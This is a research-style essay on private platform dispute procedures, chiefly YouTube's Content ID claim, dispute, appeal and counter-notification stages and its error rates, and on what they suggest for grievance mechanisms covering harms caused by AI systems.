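# Private platform adjudication as a model for resolving harms caused by AI systems

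## What private platform adjudication is and which AI harms it might cover

In private platform adjudication, a company decides disputes on its online service without a court, under procedures it designs and runs. For example, Amazon rules on shoppers' refund claims against independent merchants, and Facebook decides whether to restore posts it has taken down. In *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure*, Van Loo (2020) estimated that Amazon alone handles hundreds of millions of disputes a year, more than all United States courts combined.

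Companies mostly took on this role without planning to. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, attributes this to how few posts are plainly illegal. The person who wrote a post, the person it describes and the company that hosts it will each read the law differently, and courts will never rule on most of their disputes. Someone still has to decide, and the host does because it runs the service.

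Companies that build artificial intelligence now face complaints too, and some people with platform experience want them to draw on it. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, argue that people should be able to object to false or harmful output from an AI model, get a reply and, if the harm is severe, reach a human. Both sit on the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, so they are recommending something similar to their own institution. They describe a grievance mechanism, a standing procedure through which people who say they were harmed can complain and obtain a remedy. An AI harm is a loss or injury that an AI system's output, decision or action caused or contributed to.

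### The stages of a case

A case starts when one party, the claimant, makes a claim against another, the respondent. On Amazon, for example, a shopper may claim that a parcel never arrived. The merchant gets an email and has three days to answer before Amazon decides. If the shopper wins, the merchant pays and has 30 days to appeal with further evidence.

What happens to the content, account or money at stake while a dispute is undecided can matter more than the ruling. Van Loo describes a small firm that sold a sleep aid for puppies. Amazon delisted the firm's best-selling item after a rival alleged patent infringement. According to the firm's lawsuit, one of the patents dated from 1895 and was unenforceable, and the other covered a Japanese combustion device. The firm had to make this argument in federal court, and lost sales in the meantime. Under the rules for internet domain names, by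 contrast, the holder normally keeps a contested name until a panel or a court has ruled.

Some systems add outside review, in which people who do not work for the company reexamine the decision. Some also threaten to penalize claimants who misuse the procedure. In *Improving Content ID* (2012), YouTube warned copyright owners that they could lose access to Content ID, its system for matching uploaded videos against their recordings, if they intentionally misused it.

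Any of these stages may be missing. Facebook offered no internal appeal until 2018, fourteen years after its founding. Google's stated policy is to stay out of disputes between merchants and customers over the facts behind a bad review, because it has no reliable way to tell who is right.

### Whom the company is judging

The same stages can serve very different disputes, depending on where the company stands.

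A platform may judge disputes between two users, as eBay does between buyers and sellers. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, recalls expecting eBay to be seen as neutral because it was neither buyer nor seller, but users rarely saw it that way. eBay set the fees, chose which listings to promote and suspended accounts, so it already had a history with everyone whose dispute it judged.

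A platform may instead judge its own enforcement, as when Facebook removes a post, the user objects, and Facebook decides whether it applied its rule correctly. Goanta and Ortolani (2022), in *Unpacking content moderation*, describe social media platforms as regulators, judges and enforcers at once, and add that platforms also decide which complaints users can make. In November 2020 they checked the reporting menus of Facebook, TikTok, Twitch and Twitter. None let a user report undisclosed advertising, although EU consumer law requires users who earn money from posts to disclose sponsorship.

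Finally, the company may judge a claim against itself, as customer service departments ordinarily do. Van Loo's earlier article *Corporation as Courthouse* counts hundreds of millions of disputes a year at institutions such as Apple's customer service department, while few consumer disputes ever reach arbitration. eBay also judged claims against itself. It charged sellers a fee as soon as an auction closed, even if the winning bidder never paid, and sellers who wanted the fee back complained of hidden deadlines that seemed designed to make them miss their refund. An AI company that hears a harm claim would usually be judging itself too, but most research on platforms concerns disputes between users or reviews of enforcement.

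### A short history

Private adjudication is older than the internet. In the 1960s, American credit-card companies often ignored customers who protested a wrong charge. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 required card issuers to investigate such protests within 90 days and explain any refusal. Congress left the decision to a private company but set minimum rules for making it, and courts have seldom questioned the outcomes.

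The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) took a different route by creating a notice-and-takedown system. The U.S. Copyright Office's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that a copyright owner tells an online service about infringing material and the service removes it promptly, with no lawsuit. In exchange, the service gets a safe harbour, which is legal protection from liability for damages if it follows the required steps. The first government study of how well this works, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study*, came more than twenty years later.

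In March 1999, eBay put a link on its site to a dispute service that the academic Ethan Katsh ran from the University of Massachusetts. Katsh recalls, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, that about 200 disputes came in over two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. eBay brought the work in-house in 2003, and the system Rule's team built eventually handled more than 60 million disputes a year. Software first helped the complainant identify the problem, then helped the two sides negotiate. If they failed to agree, eBay or its payment company PayPal decided the case. Either side could move the case to the next stage without the other's agreement.

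In the other experiment, outside panels decide disputes instead of the company. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, adopted the *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) for trademark owners who object to someone else's web address. The complainant must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. The panel can only cancel the name or transfer it, and the registrar, the firm that sold the name, takes no part in the case. Panels' decisions are public, and a holder who loses has ten business days to sue before the registrar carries out the ruling. The weakness is that the complainant chooses which approved provider runs the case and ordinarily pays for it.

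YouTube launched Content ID in October 2007. BetaNews' *Google Launches New Copyright Protection on YouTube* (2007) reported that copyright owners could choose to take a share of the advertising income from other people's videos that contained their material. Uploaders could dispute a claim from the start, but if the owner rejected the dispute, some uploaders had no further recourse until YouTube added an appeal in October 2012.

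Social media platforms adopted formal procedures later. Mark Zuckerberg announced in November 2018 that Facebook would let people appeal to an independent body with binding powers, and the company published the charter of that body, the Oversight Board, in September 2019. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) then made some procedures compulsory by giving users a right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts. It has applied to most platforms since February 2024, according to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026).

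### The argument from access to justice

The case for private adjudication, and for copying it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The disputes are many, and most of them are small.
2. Courts cost more than such disputes are worth.
3. The company already holds the records that would settle them.
4. Therefore a private procedure gives more people a remedy than courts would.

Online shopping does produce many small disputes. About one purchase in a hundred on eBay goes wrong, and the average dispute concerns $100. *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013) compares eBay's 60 million disputes with the 294,336 civil cases filed in US federal district courts in a year. This overstates the gap, since most American civil suits go to state courts, but the gap would remain wide if those were included.

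The claim about cost is nearly as strong. eBay's designers considered charging a filing fee but dropped the idea because hardly anyone will pay $30 to settle a $50 dispute. Goanta and Ortolani argue that where people will not sue, the platform may be the only authority that ever hears their complaints, and a right that no platform procedure covers may have no effect in practice. eBay could afford to offer the service free because it counted the savings on customer support and the extra trade from satisfied buyers. It is less clear whether anyone would fund a free procedure for people who are not customers.

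eBay could see each user's history and account data, so it could prevent a dispute by telling an anxious buyer that the seller's parcels took seven days on average. Similarly, a company that runs a chatbot may hold the transcript of a harmful conversation. But when the claim is against that company, the claimant has to ask an opponent for the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the burden of proof among the limits on people's existing legal rights to redress.

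The argument is weakest in its conclusion that more people get a remedy, and the best-known evidence for that conclusion measures buyers' later spending instead. Rule compared what several hundred thousand eBay buyers spent in the three months before and the three months after a given month. Buyers who filed no dispute in that month spent about 108 per cent of their earlier total. Those who filed one spent about 114 per cent, and those who reached an amicable settlement spent about 117 per cent. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending by more than those who had not filed. The exception was buyers whose cases lasted more than six weeks, who held under one per cent of accounts.

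This is good evidence that a quick procedure keeps customers, but weak evidence of whether the rulings were right. Buyers were not randomly assigned to disputes, so those who filed may have been keener shoppers already, and the figures leave out the sellers who paid for the refunds. Rule had also built the system and by then ran a company that sold similar ones.

Experience with platform adjudication is most useful for judging whether companies use the records they hold fairly and whether claimants receive a real remedy. These two issues break down into four questions.

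A platform can err by acting when it should not (a false positive) or by failing to act when it should (a false negative), and published figures seldom separate the two. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned around 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. Such reversal rates can be a misleading measure of how often platforms err. eBay, for example, used to grant every buyer's first appeal against a penalty for non-payment automatically, without telling buyers. Since 98 per cent of appeals were first appeals, nearly all succeeded, whatever the merits.

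Unequal power may bias the decision. A merchant who sells only through Amazon cannot easily leave the platform over a bad ruling, and a company that would have to pay a claim has a financial interest in rejecting it.

People may file claims that they know to be unfounded. Some Amazon sellers have posted fake glowing reviews on a rival's products so that Amazon's automated checks would suspend the rival.

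Does the procedure give due process, meaning notice, reasons, a chance to respond and a decision-maker with no stake in the result? Airbnb, for example, states that it does not have to justify its suspensions.

### Four kinds of AI harm

The answers will matter differently for different injuries, because AI systems hurt people who stand in quite different relations to the company.

One kind of harm occurs when an automated decision wrongly excludes someone. Airbnb closed the account of an adult film performer who used the site to find safe places to sleep while travelling, then refused her a new one under her legal name. Van Loo connects the case to software, described in an Airbnb patent, that scores people's trustworthiness from their online lives, and notes that people it marks as risky can neither see nor contest the grounds. Platforms' experience is most relevant to this kind of harm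 because reviewing the decision means reviewing the company's own enforcement. The law offers little alternative. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examined AI laws and policies, including North Carolina's, and found none in force that gave claimants an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, challenge its role or have its error corrected.

An AI system's output may also harm third parties, even if they have no account with any company or platform. Carozza and Nossel mention a solar contractor in Minnesota who sued over AI-generated text that falsely reported accusations of deceptive sales practices. Existing platform procedures are a poor guide for such cases because they focus on whoever posted the material. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that many social media platforms treat AI-made posts as another kind of user content, which places responsibility on the people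 who create and share them and does not address the AI system.

Chatbots can also harm their own users. The family of a 14-year-old who killed himself, hoping to join a beloved chatbot in the afterlife, sued its maker, Character.AI, which invoked the constitutional protection of free speech in its defence. The argument for private adjudication based on volume and cost does not apply to a dispute as serious as one over a death.

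The remaining kind of harm occurs when an AI agent's actions hurt a stranger. An agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user, such as sending email or buying goods. Suppose an agent rearranging its user's trip cancels another traveller's booking by mistake. That traveller may have no contract with the user or the agent's maker, and may not know which company to approach. Goanta and Ortolani point to the same gap on social media, where people without an account may be unable to start a complaint at all. It is also unclear whether the agent's maker would be judging a dispute between the traveller and its customer or judging its own product.

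The remedies these victims need also differ. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) separates halting a harm, restoring the person to their earlier state, paying compensation and preventing harm before it occurs. Platforms have experience with the first two, since they already take down posts, reinstate accounts and refund purchases. Such remedies could restore the traveller's booking and clear the contractor's name in future answers. They would not make up for the contractor's lost business, and only compensation and prevention remain for the boy's family.

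## How YouTube's Content ID makes, disputes and settles a claim

Amazon decides disputes between shoppers and merchants itself, but in YouTube's Content ID, the copyright owner who made a claim also makes the first two rulings on whether it stands. YouTube runs the procedure, sets the deadlines and holds the money, but does not judge who owns the copyright. It also publishes how many claims reach each stage, so outsiders can see how far claims go, from the first match to the occasional lawsuit.

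A cellist might record herself playing a Bach suite and post the video with advertising on it. Bach's music is long out of copyright and the recording is hers, but Content ID could still match her video to a record label's album of the same suite.

### From reference file to claim

Before the cellist uploads anything, the label gives YouTube a copy of its album as a reference file, with a description and a list of the countries where the label owns the rights. YouTube turns the file into a digital fingerprint and compares every new upload with it. According to YouTube's *Using Content ID*, the system also searches videos posted before the file arrived, beginning with recent and popular ones, so a video that has been up for years can receive a claim.

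The label also chooses in advance whether to block a matching video, track its viewing figures, or take its advertising income, which YouTube calls monetizing. The uploader sometimes gets a share of that income. The label's choice can differ by country, so a video may earn it money in France and be blocked in Japan. According to YouTube, rightsholders chose to monetize over 90 per cent of claims in the second half of 2023.

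YouTube then claims the video on the label's behalf and applies the chosen policy before the video goes live, usually without anyone having listened to it. Some rightsholders can also make manual claims when the system misses a use of their work. YouTube counted 1,008,498,132 automated claims and 3,723,117 manual ones in that half-year. Uploaders disputed 0.97 per cent of the manual claims and 0.42 per cent of the automated ones. Rightsholders can check some doubtful matches before a claim takes effect, such as very short or low-confidence ones. YouTube's *Review and take action on claim issues*, a guide for claimants, calls these potential claims, and they lapse if the owner does not confirm them within 30 days.

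YouTube blocks any Short (a vertical video) that runs between one and three minutes and has an active claim, even if the copyright owner only wanted to count its views.

YouTube checks for likely matches during the upload and emails the uploader if a claim follows. The cellist can see who claimed her video and which part they claimed. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, a video can have several claims, because different owners can claim different segments, or the same segment in different countries. If she thinks a claim is right, she can leave it alone, or cut, mute or replace the music. If she belongs to YouTube's programme for creators who earn advertising income, she can sometimes share the money with the music publisher instead. She can dispute a claim she thinks is wrong.

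### The claimant rules on the dispute

A dispute goes to the label, which has 30 days to answer. It can release the claim, reinstate it, or go straight to a formal copyright removal request, which takes the video down. If it does nothing, the claim expires, and the label cannot revive it.

YouTube's *Dispute a copyright claim* explains that the claimant reviews the dispute because YouTube cannot tell who owns a work, who has a licence for it, or whether a use falls under an exception such as fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. This is reasonable for many disputes. If a film-maker says that a composer gave her permission by email, YouTube cannot know whether the composer had the right to give it.

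That answer is weaker for the cellist. Her dispute depends on whether two recordings are the same performance, which a person with both files could probably settle in minutes. YouTube has both files, but its procedure sends every kind of dispute to the claimant, including those YouTube could check itself.

The label has a stake in the answer because it collects the advertising income while its claim stands. Content ID limits this advantage mainly by counting a failure to respond against the claimant. Owners who repeatedly make erroneous claims can also lose access, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*. YouTube also warns uploaders that repeated or malicious disputes can lead to penalties against a video or channel.

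### What happens to the money and the video

If both sides want advertising on the video, the advertisements keep running during the dispute and YouTube holds the income until the case ends. How much it holds depends on whether the uploader acts within five days, the limit set in YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*. Suppose the label's claim arrives on 1 March. If the cellist disputes it by 6 March, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since 1 March and later pays it to whoever wins. If she disputes it on 20 March, the income up to then goes to the label, and YouTube holds only what the video earns from that day. The same five-day limit applies if the label rejects her dispute and she appeals.

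The limit matters most for videos that earn much of their money in the first days after release. When the arrangement went live in November 2016, YouTube defended the limit by saying that most disputes come within five days of a claim (Tubefilter, 2016). Before then, a disputed video earned nothing for anyone, so a mistaken claim could wipe out a creator's income even if the creator won.

An uploader who wins a dispute has to wait for the money. In YouTube's example, someone who files a dispute on 12 July and wins on 6 August sees the income in their account statistics between 10 and 20 September.

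Delay harms an uploader more when the video is blocked, because a blocked video earns nothing and has no viewers. An earlier version of YouTube's help page *Dispute a Content ID claim* allowed for lifting a block while the dispute was open. YouTube now offers eligible uploaders of blocked videos a faster route instead. Since September 2022, they have been able to skip the dispute and appeal directly, and the claimant must answer the appeal within seven days.

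### The appeal changes the claimant's choices

If the label reinstates its claim, the cellist can appeal, although YouTube requires some users to complete a one-time verification first. The label decides again. In September 2022, YouTube cut the time allowed for this decision from 30 days to seven.

On appeal, unlike in the first round, the label can't simply keep its claim. It has to give the claim up or ask YouTube to remove the video under copyright law. Clicking the button to reject an appeal files that removal request automatically. Claimants can reinstate several disputed claims on a video together, but they have to reject appeals one at a time.

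An uploader's appeal is awkward for a label that wants the advertising income, because a removed video earns nothing. When an uploader appeals, AWAL, a company that distributes music for artists and labels, asks its clients to choose between taking the video down and releasing the claim. AWAL tells them in *What to Do When You Receive a Message* that they can keep earning from the video only if the uploader cancels the appeal.

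The cellist has a strong reason to withdraw her appeal. The label can ask for the video to be removed immediately or in seven days. If it chooses the delay, she has a week to withdraw the appeal or delete the video. If she does neither, YouTube removes the video and gives her channel a copyright strike. If she withdraws, the label's claim stays in place permanently because, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, she can't appeal again.

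A strike counts against the whole channel, whereas a Content ID claim usually affects only one video. Strikes expire after 90 days if the user completes a short course called Copyright School, but in 2012 Vice's *NASA's Mars Rover Crashed Into a DMCA Takedown* reported that three strikes could lead to a user losing their entire Google account. The cellist therefore risks more by appealing than she did by disputing. A claimant can also file a removal request at any point in the dispute, so even the first objection carries some risk of a strike.

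### Counter-notification and the lawsuit

Once YouTube removes the video, the notice-and-takedown system of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act governs the dispute instead of the company's own rules. The cellist can file a counter-notification, the formal reply to a removal, and YouTube will then restore the video unless the claimant goes to court.

A counter-notification requires more from the uploader than a dispute does. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* requires her to give her full legal name, telephone number and physical address, explain why the removal was a mistake, and swear under penalty of perjury that she believes this in good faith. She must also accept the authority of a US federal court and agree to receive the claimant's legal papers. YouTube passes the counter-notification to the claimant, including her personal details, but a lawyer can file it for her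 to keep her address private.

The claimant then has ten US business days to send proof of legal action. YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification* requires a case that asks a court to stop the alleged infringement, so a suit for damages alone is not enough. If the uploader is based in the United States, a claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal for small copyright cases at the US Copyright Office, also qualifies. If the claimant sends proof, the video stays down while the case runs. Otherwise, YouTube restores the video, but may remove it again if the claimant sues later.

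The cellist's whole process could take nearly eight weeks if the label used all of its time. If she disputes the claim on 4 March, the label has until 3 April to answer. If it rejects the dispute that day and she appeals at once, it has until 10 April to file a removal request. If she then sends a counter-notification at once and YouTube forwards it immediately, the ten business days that follow end on about 24 April. If the label is claiming the video's income, the video is offline for only the last two weeks, even in the worst case.

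YouTube reports that it forwarded 21.4 per cent of the counter-notifications sent in response to removals from July to December 2023 and refused 75.8 per cent. It classed the remaining 2.8 per cent as "other", which includes cases where it had already restored the video. These figures cover removals through all of YouTube's copyright tools, and most of those removals did not begin as Content ID claims.

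YouTube refuses counter-notifications that lack required details, such as an address, though uploaders can correct these and try again. It also refuses those that do not explain why the uploader has a right to the material. Its example is a user who writes "I gave credit to the copyright owner", which is no defence to copying. That example is easy, but the test requires YouTube to judge whether a legal argument makes sense. The company says it cannot decide ownership or fair use, yet a YouTube reviewer reads the argument and may end the case before the claimant has to answer. YouTube does not say how many refusals were for missing details and how many were for inadequate explanations, so it is hard to know how often reviewers end cases this way.

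### How many claims reach each stage

In its report for July to December 2023, YouTube traced every Content ID claim through the stages above. It counted the outcomes in April 2024, and a few will have changed since then because users can dispute a claim at any time.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Claims nobody challenged | 1,011,862,627 | 99.58% of claims |
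| Claims that uploaders disputed | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Block claims taken straight to appeal | 94,343 | 0.01% of claims |
| Disputes that succeeded | 2,775,188 | 66.39% of disputes |
| Disputes that failed | 1,405,147 | 33.61% of disputes |
| Failed disputes that uploaders did not appeal | 1,320,482 | 93.97% of failed disputes |
| Failed disputes that uploaders appealed | 84,665 | 6.03% of failed disputes |
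| Appeals by either route | 179,008 | |
| Appeals that succeeded | 97,175 | 54.29% of appeals |
| Appeals that failed | 81,833 | 45.71% of appeals |
| Failed appeals in which the uploader cancelled or deleted the video | 68,347 | 83.52% of failed appeals |
| Failed appeals that ended in removal | 13,486 | 16.48% of failed appeals |
| Counter-notifications | 2,996 | 22.22% of those removals |

YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30 days run out. It does not distinguish a rightsholder who listens to the cellist's recording and admits the mistake from one who never opens the message. The two-thirds success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of the disputed claims were wrong, and it leaves out the claims that nobody disputed.

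About 94 per cent of people whose dispute failed stopped there, the biggest drop among those who objected to a claim. Some had presumably been wrong about their rights and accepted it. Others may have found the money too small to pursue or feared a strike. YouTube's data does not distinguish between these groups.

Uploaders who appealed won more than half the time, although the claimant still decided the outcome. Many of these claimants had already reinstated the claim after a dispute, with or without reviewing it. To reject the appeal, they had to file a legal document and might have to sue. This suggests that some claimants reinstate claims they would not defend in court, but it doesn't prove it, because uploaders also win when claimants miss the seven-day deadline, and just over half of the appeals came from uploaders who had skipped the dispute.

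More than four in five failed appeals ended with the uploader giving in during the waiting period rather than with YouTube removing the video. At the last stage, uploaders filed 2,996 counter-notifications, and YouTube reports that fewer than 1 per cent of counter-notifications led to a lawsuit or similar legal action. At that rate, fewer than 30 of more than a billion claims reached a court or tribunal, although the procedure's authority comes from copyright law.

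YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) reports that Content ID produced 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, the first period for which the company published figures. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest totals, taken from YouTube's report for that year. YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67.42 per cent of those disputes, down from 70 per cent the year before. They won 75 per cent of appeals, up from 54 per cent in late 2023. Of the 10,698 claims that reached the stage at which the rightsholder has to sue, fewer than 1 per cent led to a lawsuit.

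### Who can use the system

Only 4,454 rightsholders actively used Content ID in 2025, and they accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on YouTube. On average, each made about 562,000 claims and received almost 2,900 disputes over the year, or about eight disputes a day. The numbers must vary widely, since a major record company has far more material on the site than a small film distributor. But an average that high helps explain how disputes could expire without anyone reading them.

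YouTube limits Content ID to a small group of rightsholders. To qualify, an owner needs exclusive rights to a large body of material that users often upload. YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID* lists material that may not qualify, including compilations, remixes, gameplay footage, recordings of concerts and speeches, and music licensed without exclusivity. Approved owners sign an agreement to submit only material they control exclusively. In 2025, 7,626 rightsholders had access, slightly fewer than the 7,703 that TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reported for the year before. YouTube periodically checks whether partners still need the system and moves some of them to other tools.

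Copyright owners without Content ID have weaker tools. Any copyright owner can use a public web form to ask YouTube to remove a video, and 295,531 rightsholders did so in 2025. Another 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a channel's own videos on other channels and lets the owner ask for their removal. More than 3 million channels had access to that tool at the end of 2023. Neither route gives the owner Content ID's automatic share of advertising income, which had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion by December 2024. Independent musicians can sometimes get Content ID through a distributor, such as AWAL, that makes claims for them.

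YouTube restricts access to Content ID because of the damage a careless or dishonest user could do. One bad reference file can produce claims against thousands of videos before any person has looked at one of them. A bad request on the public form usually takes down a single video or a handful, and YouTube's staff reject some requests there as likely false. Anyone who uploads a video may have to defend it against a Content ID claim, but because of the restriction, very few uploaders can use the system to protect their own work.

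### How one bad reference file spreads

The best-known example involves NASA's live coverage of its Curiosity rover landing on Mars in August 2012. About an hour after the landing, NASA posted a 13-minute excerpt on its main YouTube channel. Ten minutes later, Vice's reporter found the video replaced by a notice that Scripps Local News had blocked it on copyright grounds.

NASA's footage has no copyright in the United States because it is a US government work. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes how Scripps, which owns television stations, used the footage in its news coverage, then uploaded that coverage and claimed it as its own. Content ID correctly matched NASA's video to Scripps's, but it could not detect that Scripps did not own that part of its broadcast. YouTube says the claims also affected other news channels and creators who had used the same footage.

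The problem lay in the reference file, so more accurate matching software would still have found the same shared footage, perhaps in more videos. In another example from YouTube, a talk show submits a whole episode as a reference, including a clip that a guest brought to promote a film. The film-maker's official upload of the film may then get a claim from the talk show. Sounds that many recordings share also cause problems. In 2012 the company Rumblefish claimed the soundtrack of a video about gathering wild salad, though the soundtrack contained only birdsong.

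YouTube restored the NASA video within hours, and Scripps apologized and changed its procedures. But NASA was much better placed than most uploaders, because its blocked video was major news and reporters were watching. Even so, Bob Jacobs, the agency's communications official, told Vice that such claims arrived about once a month. In April of that year, a Scripps claim had briefly taken down a video of a space shuttle riding on a Boeing 747. Jacobs complained that companies faced few consequences for these claims and that clearing them took too much staff time.

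A YouTube team uses software and manual review to find bad reference files. It asks the owner to cut out the problem segment, delete the whole file, or argue that the file is sound. If the owner does not reply, YouTube removes the file. Removing a file or segment also removes every claim based on it, including claims that no uploader disputed.

An uploader's own dispute does less. A label that accepts the cellist's objection can simply release her video, or it can also exclude the matching part of its reference file. If it only releases the video, she gets her income back, but the file doesn't change, and the next cellist to record that suite may get the same claim.

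## What appeals and audits reveal about error rates

In 2025, uploaders disputed about one Content ID claim in 200 and won two-thirds of those disputes. The two-thirds figure is a reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that change, and not an error rate, the share of all decisions that were wrong. It therefore does not show that most claims are wrong, and the rarity of disputes does not show that more than 99 per cent are right.

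### Why reversals do not measure errors

Appeals cover only the decisions that uploaders choose to contest. Uploaders presumably dispute the claims they expect to beat, so wrong claims are probably more common among disputed claims than among undisputed ones.

Many people with a good case never object. The digital rights group EFF attributes this to confusion and the fear of losing a channel. For *We Learn Through Mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed social media creators about copyright enforcement. Most censored or changed their work before posting because they feared penalties and could not make use of appeals. Videos that creators never post do not appear in any count of claims, so even a perfect audit of decisions would miss this harm.

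How often people object also depends on what they stand to lose. According to TorrentFreak, uploaders in 2025 appealed 9.9 per cent of the removals requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. A removal takes the video down, while most Content ID claims only divert advertising income. But the web form also attracts more bad requests, and it is unclear from the dispute rates alone how much of the gap comes from each cause.

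An uploader can win a dispute even when the claim was valid, because disputes that the rightsholder never answers also count as wins. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a small study by Berkowitz of 29 claims, in which rightsholders accepted 8 of the disputes and let the other 21 claims lapse. Some lapsed claims are indefensible, but others may be valid claims on videos that earn too little for the rightsholder to bother responding.

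A failed appeal does not prove that the claim was right. In October 2026 the company Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), YouTube took down her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter.

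### Estimating the number of wrongful claims

The number of wrongful claims depends heavily on how many wronged uploaders dispute. Call that share q. If every wronged uploader who disputes wins, and nobody else does, then the number of successful disputes equals q times the number of wrongful claims. Rearranging gives:

wrongful claims = successful disputes ÷ q

In 2025, uploaders won about 8.66 million disputes, out of some 2.5 billion claims.

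| Share of wronged uploaders who dispute (q) | Wrongful claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all of them) | 8.66 million | 0.35% |
| 0.1 (one in ten) | 86.6 million | 3.5% |
| 0.01 (one in a hundred) | 866 million | 35% |

These values of q are only illustrations, because YouTube's figures do not show how many wronged uploaders stay silent. The published statistics are consistent with an error rate of 0.35 per cent, which would be very good for a system of this size, and with one of 35 per cent, which would be terrible.

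The formula also ignores valid claims that rightsholders release for other reasons, and wronged uploaders who dispute and lose. If half of the successful disputes were against valid claims, and only two-thirds of the wronged uploaders who dispute won, the error rate at q = 0.1 would be about 2.6 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent. Corrections of that size matter much less than q, which changes the error rate a hundredfold across the table.

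Outside reviewers' reversal rates and the number of banned accounts that AI companies restore on appeal don't measure the overall error rate, because they only cover decisions that someone contested. Checking uncontested decisions too avoids this problem.

### Reading a sample of takedown notices

The best-known study of this kind, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), describes the system as it worked in 2013. It uses a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Most of the requests asked Google to remove links from its web search. The sample held about 1,800 requests from a six-month period, according to a summary of *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015). Graduate law students at Berkeley reviewed them by hand.

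Nearly 30 per cent of the copyright removal requests were of questionable validity. In about 4 per cent, the material targeted did not match the copyright work named. Another 15 per cent raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the material. About 7 per cent raised a possible fair use defence, and some senders were still targeting websites that had shut down.

If the reviewers judged correctly, a mismatch rate of about 4 per cent implies about 4.5 million fundamentally flawed requests in six months. Because of sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3.5 million to 5.5 million.

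A post on a University of Akron blog disputed the 30 per cent figure, arguing that most of the "questionable" requests were not clearly wrong and that even the mismatches, about 77 requests, included ambiguous cases such as web pages that had changed over time. The objection is fair, since a request that omits a detail may still concern a pirated film. The 30 per cent is better read as a ceiling on the errors that a reviewer could see in a notice, and the 4 per cent as a rough floor. Neither figure includes errors that a reviewer could not see there, such as a sender's false claim to own the work.

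Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that Lumen's notices are mostly Google's, so the results may not hold for other hosts. Google helped fund the research, though Urban and colleagues state that it did not influence the methods or see the results before publication. Over two-thirds of the sampled requests also concerned file-search or file-sharing sites, where a mistaken removal is less likely to suppress someone's lawful speech.

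The team also sampled requests to Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the notices themselves. Seventy per cent of the sampled requests raised serious questions. But one person had sent 53 per cent of them, all probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the questionable share falls to about 36 per cent. An average for the whole service would be a poor guide for a small photographer with a valid complaint, or for the owner of a website that this person targeted.

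People who write their own notices therefore seem to make at least as many mistakes as software. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were worse on average, and that the trouble with automation was that it generated so many requests that meaningful human review became difficult or impossible. In interviews and surveys covering nearly three dozen online services and notice senders, the services generally described counter-notices as impractical and rarely used. This suggests that q was low, but not how low.

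Seng (2015, 2021) used software to check automated notices in bulk for errors such as missing formal details and misidentified copyright owners. Software can check many more notices than law students can read, but it is less able to judge whether a parody is fair use. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2017) examined notices about Israeli websites and found people using the copyright procedure for purposes that had little to do with copyright. Both projects, like the American one, describe the early and middle 2010s.

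All three tested what claimants asked for, but not how hosts responded. A host may refuse a bad request, so the share of bad requests can be higher than the share of wrong removals.

### Testing Content ID with known answers

In a newer method, researchers give the system material whose correct treatment they already know. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube. Content ID claimed 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 per cent of those it should have claimed.

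In a preliminary draft from July 2026, Arnórsson and colleagues describe testing YouTube's Content ID by uploading private, blank videos with music. Four thousand videos contained 30-second clips of copyright recordings from thousands of genres and from both popular and obscure artists. Another 790 contained classical music that should never receive a Content ID claim, because the compositions were out of copyright and the recordings carried Creative Commons licences, which YouTube excludes from Content ID.

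| Music in the video | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 protected recordings | 2,186 (54.65%) | 1,814 (45.35%) |
| 790 classical recordings free of claims | 359 (45.44%) | 431 (54.56%) |

When Content ID claimed a protected recording, it identified the right work 97.9 per cent of the time. With the classical recordings, it usually recognised the composition but attached the claim to the wrong performance, as with the cellist and her Bach suite.

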